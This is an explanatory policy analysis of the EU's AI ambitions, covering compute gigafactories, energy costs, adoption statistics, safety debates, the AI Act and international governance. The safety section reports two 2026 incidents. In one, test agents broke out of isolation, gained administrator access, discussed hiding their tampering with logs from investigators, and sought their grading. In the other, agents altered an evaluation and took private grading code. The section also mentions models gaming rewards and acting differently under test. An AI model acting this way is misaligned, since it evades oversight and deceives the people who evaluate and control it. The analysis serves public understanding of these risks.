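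European industry often pays two to three times as much for electricity as its American competitors. If a European operator paid €100 per megawatt-hour and an American one paid €40, a site with 100,000 processors would cost about €74 million a year more to power in Europe. The site's equipment would cost €5 billion, at the €50,000 per processor implied by €30 billion for 600,000, or €1 billion a year over five years of use. The extra electricity bill would equal about 7% of that yearly equipment cost, which is a disadvantage but wouldn't be decisive by itself.

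Waiting for a grid connection can do more damage. The energy think tank Ember found in 2025 that new data centres in Europe's main hubs, such as Frankfurt, Amsterdam and Dublin, typically wait seven to ten years. A consortium that already has its chips loses about €1 billion of their useful life for each year without power. It can avoid that loss by delaying the purchase, but then it has nothing to sell. Data centres already use more than a fifth of Ireland's metered electricity, and the grid operator largely stopped connecting new ones around Dublin. The far north and the Portuguese coast therefore have an advantage in access to power.

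The war in the Middle East made energy more expensive and more political. Von der Leyen (2026), in *Statement by President von der Leyen with President Costa and President Christodoulides*, said that Europe's bill for imported fossil fuels had risen by more than €25 billion in 54 days. That increase is nearly the price of seven gigafactories, and it bought no additional energy. Gas-fired power stations often set the price of electricity in Europe, so higher gas prices can raise data centres' electricity bills even if they burn no gas themselves. Data centres also compete for power with households and steelworks, and a government that gives AI cheap electricity will have to explain that to voters.

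The Commission's special envoy for industrial AI, Jim Hagemann Snabe, presented a blueprint on 30 November 2026. Snabe, a former co-chief executive of the software company SAP, wants to triple Europe's share of the world's AI computing to 15% by 2030. NewsIreland.EU calls this an EU target, although an envoy's recommendations do not bind the EU.

Tripling a share is much harder than tripling capacity, because the rest of the world is building too. Europe's capacity must grow by three times the factor by which world capacity grows. If world capacity doubled every year for the four years to 2030, it would grow 16-fold and Europe's would have to grow 48-fold. Stan reports that the seven gigafactories would more than double the EU's AI computing. Doubling would raise a 5% share to about 9.5% if nobody else built anything, but the share would stay at 5% if total world capacity also doubled. The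 target is therefore out of reach without very large private investment beyond the gigafactories, much of which might come from American cloud companies. Data centres they own in Europe would count towards the 15% if capacity is measured by location.

### How many companies use AI

The EU knows more about its companies' use of AI than about its governments'. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, surveys businesses with at least ten employees every year. In 2025, 20% of them used some form of AI, up from 13.5% a year earlier. The larger the company, the more likely it is to use AI:

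| Number of employees | Share using AI in 2024 | Share using AI in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 49 | 11% | 17% |
| 50 to 249 | 21% | 30% |
| 250 or more | 41% | 55% |

The differences between countries are even wider. In Denmark 42% of companies used AI, followed by Finland with 38% and Sweden with 35%. Romania had the lowest share at 5%, and Poland and Bulgaria were between 8% and 9%. Companies in all these countries could buy much the same American models at similar prices, so a lack of European models can't explain why a Danish company was eight times as likely to use AI as a Romanian one. Skills, company size and earlier investment in software are more likely reasons.

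The survey counts a company that occasionally translates a letter with AI the same as one that runs its factory with it. It also leaves out hospitals and public offices, although the leaders want public administrations to use AI more. Comparisons with the United States are difficult because the official surveys use different questions. The European Investment Bank (EIB) asked companies in Europe and the United States the same questions and found in 2025 that a little over a third in each used generative AI, but American companies used it in more parts of the business.

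The Commission's main plan for increasing the use of AI is the Apply AI Strategy of October 2025. It covers public administration and ten industries, including health care, manufacturing, energy and farming. Under its "AI first" principle, organisations should consider AI whenever they make a strategic decision, while weighing the risks. The Commission also wants to turn the EU's regional digital advice centres into places where small companies can try AI and get help with it.

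The strategy has about €1 billion, mostly from existing programmes. Eurostat's survey represents roughly 1.5 million companies, so this comes to about €650 per company if nothing goes to hospitals or town halls, which might pay for a day of advice. Public authorities would spend ten times as much on the gigafactories if they get the next budget, an odd balance for a Union that says it wants faster adoption. Money may not be the main obstacle, though. A bakery with 15 employees needs someone with time to work out where AI would help, and subsidies for processors won't provide that.

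### What companies have gained from it

The most useful European evidence comes from a 2026 study by Aldasoro and colleagues at the Bank for International Settlements and the EIB, which used survey data on more than 12,000 companies. Productive companies may be more likely to buy AI, so comparing users with non-users would mislead. The economists instead matched European companies with similar American ones and used the American companies' adoption to isolate the effect of AI. They found that AI raised labour productivity by about 4% on average, with no sign of job losses in the short run. Medium-sized and large companies gained most, as did those that also spent on software, data and training.

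This is a believable result for a technology that many companies had only just started to use. The method depends on American adoption having no other connection with European productivity, which may not hold if one industry booms worldwide. The data also predate the most capable models of 2026.

A rough calculation shows what wider use might bring. If the share of companies using AI doubled from 20% to 40% and each new user gained 4%, average productivity would rise by

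0.20 × 0.04 = 0.008, or 0.8%.

In an economy of nearly €19 trillion, that is about €150 billion a year. The estimate is probably too high for AI as it was then, because most of the companies not yet using it are small, and the study found smaller gains in small companies. Better models could increase the gain. Using a different method, economists at the International Monetary Fund estimated in 2025 a gain of a similar order of magnitude for Europe, about 1% in total over five years.

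Both estimates are much smaller than the gains some workers achieve on single tasks. In an American study of more than 5,000 customer-service agents, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that those with an AI assistant solved 15% more problems per hour, and beginners gained far more. But a faster answer saves the company little if the customer then waits three weeks for a spare part. To benefit fully, companies have to reorganise work around the tool, which takes years.

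### Should Europe put use before building?

Snabe thinks the winner will be "the society that is best at putting AI to work" rather than the region with the most powerful AI. Some historical evidence supports this view. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries led past industrial revolutions more by spreading new technologies throughout their economies than by inventing them. The United States, for instance, trained large numbers of ordinary engineers, while Germany had many of the best scientists.

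The productivity figures also support putting AI adoption ahead of building capacity. A company gets the 4% productivity gain whether it uses a French or an American model, and it can start this month, while a gigafactory earns nothing until it opens in 2028.

Von der Leyen objects that value created in Europe must be "retained here for Europe". If European companies use American models, some of the gain leaves as fees, and how much depends on competition among suppliers. Suppose AI saves a company €400,000 a year and the service costs €100,000. The company keeps three-quarters of the gain, and Europe is better off than if the company had waited for a European model. A supplier without rivals could raise its price until most of the saving was gone. So the argument justifies keeping several suppliers in the market, which European ones would help with, but not making companies wait for them.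 Ireland's AI minister, Niamh Smyth, has similarly said that Europe can shape its digital future while "remaining open to international cooperation".

Wider use of AI also makes Europe more dependent on foreign suppliers. This dependence is a better reason to build AI capacity in Europe than the fees are, though a backup for essential services would be enough to address it.

The main objection to building first is that customers may not come. A gigafactory's equipment costs about the same whether it is busy or idle. If a processor costs €50,000 and lasts five years, or 43,800 hours, each hour that the operator sells has to recover

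€50,000 ÷ (43,800 × u) = €1.14 ÷ u,

where u is the share of hours sold. That is €1.14 when the site is full, €1.90 at 60% and €3.42 at one third, all before electricity and staff. A half-empty site must charge more than a full competitor, and this drives away the customers it still has. A new generation of chips would make matters worse, since rivals could then offer the same computing for less.

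Open Future doubts that European demand will fill the sites at first. The tender lets large foreign cloud companies act as anchor customers, so Microsoft, for example, could rent much of a gigafactory and resell the capacity under its own terms. This would reduce the risk of unused capacity, but much of the new computing power might go to the companies that European start-ups hoped to avoid. It also objects that the EU is betting on one kind of AI. Very large computing centres are the wrong thing to build if hospitals and factories mostly want small models that run on modest machines.

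Private investors would bear most of the loss from overbuilding, since the authorities pay only for hours that a site delivers. Taxpayers could still lose money if the authorities buy hours that their researchers don't need. The authorities may resell those hours, but the price would be low in a glut. Taxpayers could also lose money through public development banks, which may invest in the consortia.

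Building too little is also risky, because data centres and power lines take years to complete. If Europe waits until its companies are short of computing, the shortage will last until the end of the decade. If European investors are too cautious, as the steering note for Dublin suggested, the purchase guarantee is a sensible remedy. If they are holding back because they have assessed the likely demand as too small, the guarantee only transfers part of a bad investment to the public.

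The two-phase contract gives the EU a way to test demand. The EU could help build the first 220,000 processors, then release money for the rest only where European users have booked most of the existing hours. Grid connections should not wait for that test, because they take longest and a steelworks or heat-pump factory could use the power if AI did not. Advice and training for small companies are cheap enough to expand now and would create some of the demand that the gigafactories lack. Snabe's 15% target fits this approach badly, despite his emphasis on use, because it counts all installed processors, even those in a gigafactory with no customers.

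## AI safety and the EU's own rules

If more companies and public offices use AI, its failures will reach more people. Stanciuc observed that the leaders met in Dublin after a year of incidents with "rogue AI agents". An agent is an AI program that works through a task in many steps with little supervision, and a rogue one breaks the limits its operators set. Stanciuc wrote that safety used to be a Brussels speciality but had suddenly become everyone's concern.

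### Misuse, accident and loss of control

The word "safety" covers several dangers. Misuse means that someone deliberately uses AI to do harm. A criminal might, for example, have a model search a hospital's software for a way in. In an accident, nobody intends the harm. A model that summarises patients' notes might leave out an allergy, causing a doctor to prescribe the wrong drug. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. An agent would be out of control if it copied itself to computers its owner couldn't reach and kept working after the owner cancelled the task.

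Misuse, malfunction and loss of control need different remedies. A supplier can reduce misuse by refusing suspicious customers, but this does not protect patients when a careful doctor uses a faulty program. A hospital can withdraw that program after the first accident, but people cannot withdraw a system once they have lost control of it.

According to Politico, the flaw-finding models that prompted the debate raised fears mainly of misuse. The day before the meeting, Carolan also wrote about escalating cyber threats across the EU. Geoffrey Hinton, the second of Costa's two guests, was more worried about losing control of AI.

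### What Hinton said, and which dates are his

Hinton spoke to the leaders behind closed doors, and such sessions have no public transcript. Burne (2026) reports in *‘Godfather of AI’ warns humanity could be ‘toast’* that Hinton warned humanity could be "toast" if people cannot control AI. It is unclear whether he said this to the leaders, to reporters or to both.

Before the meeting, *Nobelprisvindende professor advarer* (Sanganee, 2026), a Danish article based on a report in The Telegraph, reported that Hinton would warn the leaders about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Hinton said he had been telling audiences that AI might overtake humans within ten years. He then went to lectures by Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, who thought it might happen within 18 months, which Hinton called frightening.

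Christiano gave the lectures in Toronto from 9 to 11 November, in a series named after Hinton. According to Forbes Australia's *'Sock puppets'* (2026), he said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Kalaycı (2026), in *Yapay Zeka Kontrolü Üç Yılda Kaybedilebilir*, adds that Christiano wanted people to take the risk seriously even for the next six to twelve months. In September, after a closed meeting at the US Capitol, Hinton had said that "perhaps one year" was left to set limits on AI, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026).

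| Period | Whose estimate | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | Hinton, before he heard the lectures | AI may become more intelligent than people |
| 18 months | Christiano, as Hinton recalled him | The same |
| 3 years | Christiano | A high risk that AI takes over |
| 6 to 12 months | Christiano | A risk already worth taking seriously |
| Perhaps 1 year | Hinton, in September | Time left for governments to set limits |

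The headline of Sanganee's article attributes "AI will kill us in three years" to Hinton, but none of his quoted words mention three years or predict that everyone will die. The three-year figure comes from Christiano, who spoke of a high risk rather than making a prediction. Hinton set a one-year deadline for politicians, which, counted from September 2026, would expire about seven months after the leaders' next debate on AI.

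### Hinton's argument and the replies

The underlying argument, which does not depend on any one of the dates, is that AI systems will soon exceed human ability and may pursue aims that nobody intended, and that nobody knows how to keep control of a system that does both.

There is good evidence that AI models are quickly becoming more capable. They already outperform most specialists in parts of mathematics and programming. If the length of the software tasks they can manage kept doubling every 3.6 months, which is METR's rate, it would grow 32-fold over Christiano's 18 months and about 1,000-fold over three years.

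No one can be sure that such a trend will last for ten doublings. Software tasks also suit AI unusually well because a program either passes its tests or fails them, while negotiating a budget gives no such quick and clear result to learn from.

Hinton's own forecasts are another reason for caution. In 2016 he said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years. Ten years later, many hospitals are short of radiologists. *‘We’re creating alien beings’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang, then chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, attacked Hinton's predictions in October 2026. Hinton answered with the phrase in the title and joined 400 scientists who wanted a global body to contain AI.

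Huang's company made its money from AI's growth, but the criticism is fair about dates. Hinton was wrong about radiologists and may also be wrong about when superintelligence will arrive. Even so, his older and more cautious estimate of ten years matters for decisions the leaders are taking now. The long-term budget they are negotiating runs until 2034, and a data centre approved this year could still be in use in 2036.

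The claim about unintended aims rests on how developers train models. They give a model tasks, score the results and adjust the model so that it scores higher next time, rather than writing down its aims line by line. A model that finds a shortcut to a high score gets the same reward as one that does the work. For example, if a company trained a customer-service model only on customers' ratings, the model might learn to promise unauthorised refunds. According to Forbes Australia, Christiano worries that models are learning to game their grading in this way.

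Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, has long objected that intelligence does not lead to a wish to dominate. He argues that people have such wishes because they evolved in competing groups, and that engineers can give machines other goals. Hinton partly agrees. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* reports that on 20 October in Tenerife he urged developers to build a lasting concern for people into AI. But he doubted that this concern would survive in systems able to surpass people and rewrite their own code.

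LeCun's objection shows that harmful aims are not inevitable, but not that developers can reliably prevent them. Hinton's argument depends only on such aims being possible.

The evidence indicates that developers' current methods of controlling AI models leave gaps. Developers test a model before release, but it may behave differently if it recognises the test. People may also find a way around the safeguards developers add, as apparently happened with Fable 5 in June. Engineers cannot read a model's aims directly from the billions of numbers that make it up.

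The best reply is that developers can control a model without such understanding. A bank does not know every employee's motives, so it limits what each one can do, keeps records and requires a second signature for large payments. Developers can likewise restrict the access of a model they do not trust, monitor it and have a human approve any serious step. This works as long as the restrictions hold, which is harder to guarantee if the model is better at finding weaknesses in them than the people who designed them.

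Even if Hinton is right on all of this, it doesn't follow that humanity is "toast". Engineers might lose control of an agent in one data centre and cut the power the next morning. Losing control would lead to catastrophe only if the system's aims conflicted with human survival and it had the means to act on them against resistance. The argument therefore supports taking precautions much better than it supports any particular date for a catastrophe.

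### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was testing the agents' cybersecurity skills and had meant to keep them isolated.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unapproved message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be to learn how OpenAI scored the test, rather than to steal the answers. Sanganee relays Christiano's account that the agents gained administrator access and discussed how to make people believe they had not tampered with the log files, which record what a program has done. Christiano concluded that the agents cared about overcoming security measures and were indifferent to people. He wondered whether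 later models would treat people as another obstacle.

The incident supports Hinton's argument about unintended aims. OpenAI wanted to measure a skill, but hundreds of agents began trying to find out how OpenAI was measuring it. Isolation also failed at one of the world's leading AI companies, which presumably had the money and motive to get it right. If the agents did discuss deceiving investigators, monitoring agents through their logs is less reliable than it looks.

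It is weaker evidence of a system beyond human control. OpenAI kept control of its business and its computers, and METR could later study what the agents had done. Trying to learn how a test is marked is also very different from seeking power. And the test was about cybersecurity, where breaking into something can count as success, unlike in a task such as summarising patients' notes.

The figure of 700 may also mislead. Agents that run on the same model tend to reason alike, so one fault in training can appear 700 times, whereas 700 employees who joined a break-in would each have decided for themselves. The number is therefore weaker evidence of a conspiracy but more worrying in practice, because a company that runs thousands of copies cannot count on some of them to restrain the others. About 500 of the agents on the message board did not join, but there is no sign that this stopped the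 rest.

A second incident came closer to the systems people use to control AI. On 19 July, five agents ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed an evaluation's settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026). An agent that can alter its own test can make itself look safer or more capable than it is.

From OpenAI's point of view, both incidents were accidents involving a temporary and partial loss of control. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". At the Dublin AI conference on 14 October, a co-founder of Google DeepMind described recent incidents as "early warning shots", and the Commission's Henna Virkkunen said hacking and so-called rogue AI undermined trust in the technology, according to The Irish Times' *Tech leaders outline AI dangers and opportunities at Dublin summit* (2026). California sued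 OpenAI on 16 November, three days after the leaders' meeting, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable.

### What the AI Act requires of the largest models

The EU already had a law for such models before the break-in. Most of the AI Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, but one chapter covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of tasks. Since 2 August 2025, every developer that offers such a model in the EU has had to document it, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright law and publish a summary of the training material. Open-weight models are exempt from some of these duties.

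Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for risks that could spread widely through the EU's economy or society. The Act presumes such risk if a developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train the model. An H100 processor performs roughly 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second in training, so the threshold corresponds to

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ seconds on one chip,

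or about 290,000 days. A gigafactory with 75,000 such chips would pass it in less than four days.

The threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the computing used to train a model rather than the danger the model poses. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing, so a dangerous model may one day fall below the threshold. The Commission can individually designate such a model as posing systemic risk. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but can argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

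Developers of these models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft, and report serious incidents without undue delay. Under the Act, serious incidents include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights.

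The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) turns these general duties into procedures. It is voluntary, but following it is a recognised way for a company to show that it complies with the law. Signatories to its safety chapter must always examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; large-scale manipulation; and loss of control. They set risk limits in advance, describe each model's safety measures in a report to the AI Office, and in many cases bring in outside evaluators. The deadline for a first incident report is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for most other serious harm.

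OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act, but has to show the AI Office by other means that it complies.

EU law therefore already recognises the danger that Hinton described, but it is less clear whether it covered the Hugging Face break-in. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. The Commission considers that the duties for the largest models apply throughout their life, including development, if the company later sells them in the EU. A model that a company uses only in its own laboratory could still fall outside the Act. This gap is serious because the break-in started inside a test, and the most capable models spend months in laboratories before anyone can buy them.

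### Enforcement since August 2026

For the first year, developers had duties but the Commission could not punish them for breaches. Since 2 August 2026 its AI Office has been able to demand documents, examine a model itself and require a developer to reduce a risk. The Commission can restrict a model, order its withdrawal from the EU market, and impose fines. For a developer with worldwide annual turnover T, the maximum fine is

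the larger of €15 million and 0.03 × T.

A company with sales of €50 billion could pay up to €1.5 billion. Below €500 million in sales, the fixed amount of €15 million is larger, so a start-up with sales of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of its sales. The AI Office is supposed to take a company's size into account when it sets the fine. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into line with the rules.

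The Commission does not appear to have fined any developer under these powers in the first four months, but that is too short a period to judge the law ineffective. Under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, the Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023 and issued its first fine, of €120 million, two years later. But if AI cases take as long, a model may be obsolete before its developer pays. The power to demand information and restrict a model therefore matters more than the fine, provided the AI Office has enough specialists to use it.

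In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into sexualised images that users had made with Grok, the AI model built into X. The Commission used the Digital Services Act because its powers over model developers had not yet taken effect. The affair influenced the revision of the AI Act.

### What the Digital Omnibus on AI changes

The Commission proposed that revision, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in November 2025. In March 2026 the leaders asked for agreement by July. The member states' ambassadors confirmed the final compromise on 13 May (Council of the European Union, *Summary Record*, 2026), and ministers adopted the law on 29 June. The process took just over seven months, compared with more than three years for the AI Act.

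Employment, social policy and health ministers adopted the Omnibus without debate, in one batch with a law on scrapping old cars. Any formation of the Council of the EU can pass a law once the ambassadors have settled the text. The Council of the European Union's *Draft Minutes* (2026) record votes against the cars law but none against the Omnibus.

| Rule | Original date | Date under the Omnibus |
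|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment, credit and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Technical marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual content without the consent of the person shown | None | 2 December 2026 |
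| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for those developers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

"High-risk" here means a use that can seriously affect a person's safety or rights. A company that sells recruitment software, for instance, will have to check its data for bias, keep records, allow a person to overrule the program and document all of this. The Omnibus postpones these duties by 16 months. The earlier bans, such as the one on social scoring, stay in force.

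Other changes affect how companies comply. Firms with up to about 750 employees get some of the concessions that the Act had reserved for smaller ones. Companies can use sensitive personal data more freely to look for bias, because checking whether software disadvantages an ethnic group requires knowing who belongs to it. The AI Office takes over supervision of many applications whose developer also made the underlying model, so a single authority can examine both.

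The Commission must also decide by 2 August 2027 where existing product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does, and limit the Act's requirements there. By 1 August it must publish guidelines on how the two sets of rules fit together. In the minutes, it objected to both deadlines. It reasonably argued that new overlaps will appear as product laws change, and that a fixed date could turn a permanent mechanism into a "one-time exercise". It was less convincing in arguing that guidelines published a year before the rules apply might be unreliable. A manufacturer may need more than a year to redesign a medical device, so early guidance with some errors could be more useful to it than perfect guidance in July 2028.

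### Do simpler rules help or harm?

Supporters of the Omnibus say companies would have had to follow rules under the old timetable before those rules were fully explained. European standards bodies were supposed to supply detailed technical standards in 2025 but missed the date. Without them, a company cannot easily tell how much testing is enough, so it may hire expensive lawyers or keep its product off the market. A European firm with 20 employees cannot spread such costs over many customers the way a large American company can.

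The heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, ASML and Airbus, asked for a two-year pause in July 2025, soon after Sweden's prime minister called for one. The leaders unanimously backed simpler EU rules at their February retreat, according to *Remarks by President António Costa at the press conference* (2026).

Opponents of the postponement say it leaves people less protected while AI spreads. The campaign network European Digital Rights and more than a hundred other organisations warned in November 2025 that the Commission's wider digital proposals would roll back fundamental rights. They argue that companies had known the AI Act's dates since 2024 and that a postponement rewards those that did not prepare. A job applicant rejected by faulty software in 2027 can still use data protection and discrimination law, but will find it harder to prove what went wrong if the employer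 had no duty to keep records.

Some governments that voted for the law shared part of this concern. Belgium made its agreement "contingent" on the ban on non-consensual sexual content and regretted the delay in labelling. It also wanted more encouragement for companies to check for bias using synthetic data instead of real people's details. Greece expressed "strong dissatisfaction" with the four extra months for labelling, which it linked to trust in information and the protection of democracy. Sweden and Latvia elected parliaments during those months. But the delay covered only the hidden technical marks that older systems must add. People who publish deepfakes have had to disclose them since August.

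Neither side has strong evidence of the law's effect, because the high-risk rules have never applied. Those rules can hardly be the reason so few EU companies used AI in 2025, unless companies held back for fear of them. Adoption also differed widely between Denmark and Romania, although both are subject to the same AI Act. The Omnibus will probably make little difference to overall adoption, but it may matter a good deal to small firms that sell recruitment or medical software.

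The missing standards justified postponing the rules once, but they would be a poor reason to do so again, because companies that expect another delay have no reason to prepare. The Commission originally wanted to tie the start of the rules to the availability of standards, but Parliament and the Council of the EU chose fixed dates, which give the people affected a deadline they can hold the EU to.

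The dispute has little to do with Hinton's warning, because the rules that the Omnibus delays deal mostly with accidents and unfair treatment in particular uses. The Omnibus left in place the duties on loss of control, which apply to the developers of the largest models. A leader could therefore support both later dates for recruitment software and stricter supervision of frontier models without contradiction.

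### Safety in the leaders' discussion

The public heard little of this detail from Dublin. The leaders and their guests discussed how Europe could build an AI industry while developing the technology responsibly, according to Euronews' *EU leaders debate benefits and dangers of AI at Dublin summit* (2026). Burne lists regulation and global governance among the subjects, and Kalaycı adds international cooperation on the safety of advanced systems. The leaders announced no changes to the AI Act and no new duties for developers.

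In his remark about trust, Costa treated safety mainly as a condition for adoption. The host, Micheál Martin, had gone somewhat further in September, when he endorsed a declaration at the United Nations calling for greater oversight of advanced models, according to NewsIreland.EU's *Taoiseach demands AI in human hands* (2026).

Hinton's more demanding proposal, Kalaycı reports, would require developers to prove to an independent body that an advanced model is safe before anyone uses it, much as drug companies must for medicines. Under the AI Act, a developer assesses its own model and may release it without permission. The AI Office can intervene, but in practice it would often have to show that something was wrong. Hinton would put the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the model best and profits from it.

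The comparison with medicines has limits. Drug trials measure effects that doctors know how to recognise, but there is no agreed test for whether a model will stay under control. Trials also take years, and a frontier model can be overtaken within one. If only the EU required approval, European hospitals and cyber defenders would wait for models that attackers elsewhere might already have. This time, European governments would be imposing the kind of delay that Europeans resented in June.

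A smaller step would be to close the gap that the Hugging Face break-in exposed. The EU could require developers that sell models in Europe to also report serious incidents in internal tests, even if the model involved never goes on sale. This would not delay any products, and the AI Office would learn of the next break-in from the company responsible. The leaders could ask the Commission to propose the change.

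## Europe's part in international AI governance

A European duty to report incidents would apply only to developers that sell in Europe. Most frontier models come from the United States and China, and an agent that escapes from a laboratory in California can break into a hospital's computers in Lyon even if its developer has no European customers. The EU therefore has a practical reason to pursue Costa's third aim in Dublin, contributing to international cooperation on AI governance. "Governance" covers laws, standards, inspections and other means by which governments and companies control how people develop and use AI.

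According to Carolan, the leaders were to discuss how Europe could help govern advanced AI. That could mean anything from giving a speech in Geneva to granting foreign inspectors the right to enter a European data centre.

### Talks, standards, inspections and treaties

The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is a forum where governments exchange views without having to act on them afterwards. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, an account by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts attendance at over 4,200 people from more than 170 countries. A meeting this large can show where governments agree, but it is poorly suited to drafting rules.

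A shared technical standard is a written method that organisations in different countries follow. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its AI systems, and a company can hire an auditor to certify that it complies. Standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. No settled standard exists yet for testing frontier models, so laboratories in Paris and Seoul could test the same model and disagree about whether it is dangerous.

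Mutual inspection means each side lets the other check its sites. Brazil and Argentina, which once suspected each other of wanting nuclear weapons, have done this since 1991 through a joint agency called ABACC. Inspectors from each country visit the other's nuclear plants.

A binding treaty creates duties in international law. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. The treaty restricts trade in these chemicals with countries outside it, which gave reluctant countries a reason to join.

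The EU and the United States have already signed a treaty on AI, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, in September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is not part of the EU. The convention aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when people use AI. It excludes national defence and sets no limit on how capable a model may become, so it does little about the dangers that Hinton described.

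Inspection would be harder for AI than for nuclear material. An inspector can weigh uranium and seal the container, but anyone with access to a finished model can copy it onto a few hard drives. From the outside, a data centre training a dangerous model looks the same as one forecasting the weather. A gigafactory could also complete a training run that passes the AI Act's threshold in under four days, so it could finish seven between monthly visits. Inspectors would need permanent access to the operator's records, or devices in the chips that report how customers use them. Governments that fear espionage will hesitate to grant either.

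### The proposals of 2026

The UN process is the furthest along because it already exists. In August 2025 the General Assembly created both the Dialogue and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which is supposed to give governments a common account of the evidence. The EU's statement in Geneva supported "a credible, independent scientific baseline" as a way to avoid a race to the bottom. This aim is modest but sensible, since governments that disagree about whether models can deceive their testers are unlikely to agree on a limit. The United States is less supportive. In February 2026, it and Paraguay cast the only General Assembly votes against appointing the panel's 40 members.

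China wants a larger role in writing the rules. In July Xi Jinping called for wider cooperation on AI at a conference in Shanghai attended by representatives of more than two dozen countries, including leading countries of the Global South. According to InternetUA, he presented China as the leader of a new global order in AI. At the previous year's conference, Premier Li Qiang had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, possibly based in Shanghai. Developing countries could benefit considerably from the organisation if China shares models and training. It is less attractive to the EU because a body led by China is unlikely to inspect Chinese developers strictly.

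The same month, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, called for a regulatory body under US leadership that would set standards for testing AI models. The case for US leadership is that most of the models are American and the US government can compel their developers to cooperate. But Hassabis heads one of the companies that the body would test, and his proposal depends on a government that has shown little interest in it. European governments would also have to trust test results from a country that had just cut them off from two models. A looser alternative has existed since November 2024, when the Commission joined the United States, Britain, Japan and six other governments in a network of public bodies that test AI. The United States was its first chair, but the network exists for cooperation and cannot impose standards on its members.

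In September the heads of the AI companies began asking for limits on their own companies. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said on 12 September that the industry had to slow down. People in the industry use the term "pacing" for building stronger models slowly enough for safety work to keep up. Amodei wanted outside evaluators and an antitrust waiver, which would let rival companies coordinate on safety without breaking competition law (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*). Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Large American technology companies also signed a non-binding code of conduct that month, according to The Brussels Times.

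Amodei gave more detail in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which proposed that governments should be able to block risky training, and that a company should wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. A company can choose to let evaluators in immediately, but a compulsory wait needs a law, and for now only the US government could impose one on the leading developers. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry writes rules to suit itself. Large companies can meet requirements that would put a small rival out of business. But a developer that slows down alone loses customers to those that do not, so a sincere developer would also ask for a common rule.

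On 13 October Hinton and Yoshua Bengio joined about 400 scientists in an open letter calling for an international body on containment, which means keeping a model inside the computers its developer has assigned to it. Constantin reports that the body would set containment standards for models that can hack and would record containment failures, a narrower role than that of a world AI regulator. Air accident investigators similarly publish their findings so that airlines in other countries can fix the same faults. After the Hugging Face break-in, a shared record of failures would have been useful to every company that runs such tests. However, governments do not have to respond to an open letter, and the body would depend on developers to report their own failures.

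### What influence the EU has

Supporters of a strong European role point to the EU's large market, the first broad law on AI, the Dutch machines that print advanced chips, and decades of experience making rules across borders. Each gives the EU some influence, though over different things.

The best-developed argument for Europe's influence rests on the size of its market. The EU has about 450 million people and roughly a sixth of the world's economic output. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford explains how EU rules can spread without a treaty. A company that wants to sell in Europe has to follow them there. With some rules, making a single product for all markets costs less than making a separate one for Europe, so the company follows them everywhere.

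| Possible European rule | Cost of following it only in Europe | Cost of following it everywhere | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave certain material out of training | A second training run | A slightly weaker model | Often worldwide |
| Label AI-generated pictures | A setting for each country | Some annoyed users | Either |
| Wait six months before selling a stronger model | Six months of European sales | Six months of all sales, and perhaps the lead over rivals | Europe only |

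Testing resembles the first row, because customers elsewhere get the same model that the company tested for Europe. The EU can therefore use its market to spread better testing, but not to bring about the slowdown in development that the company heads were discussing.

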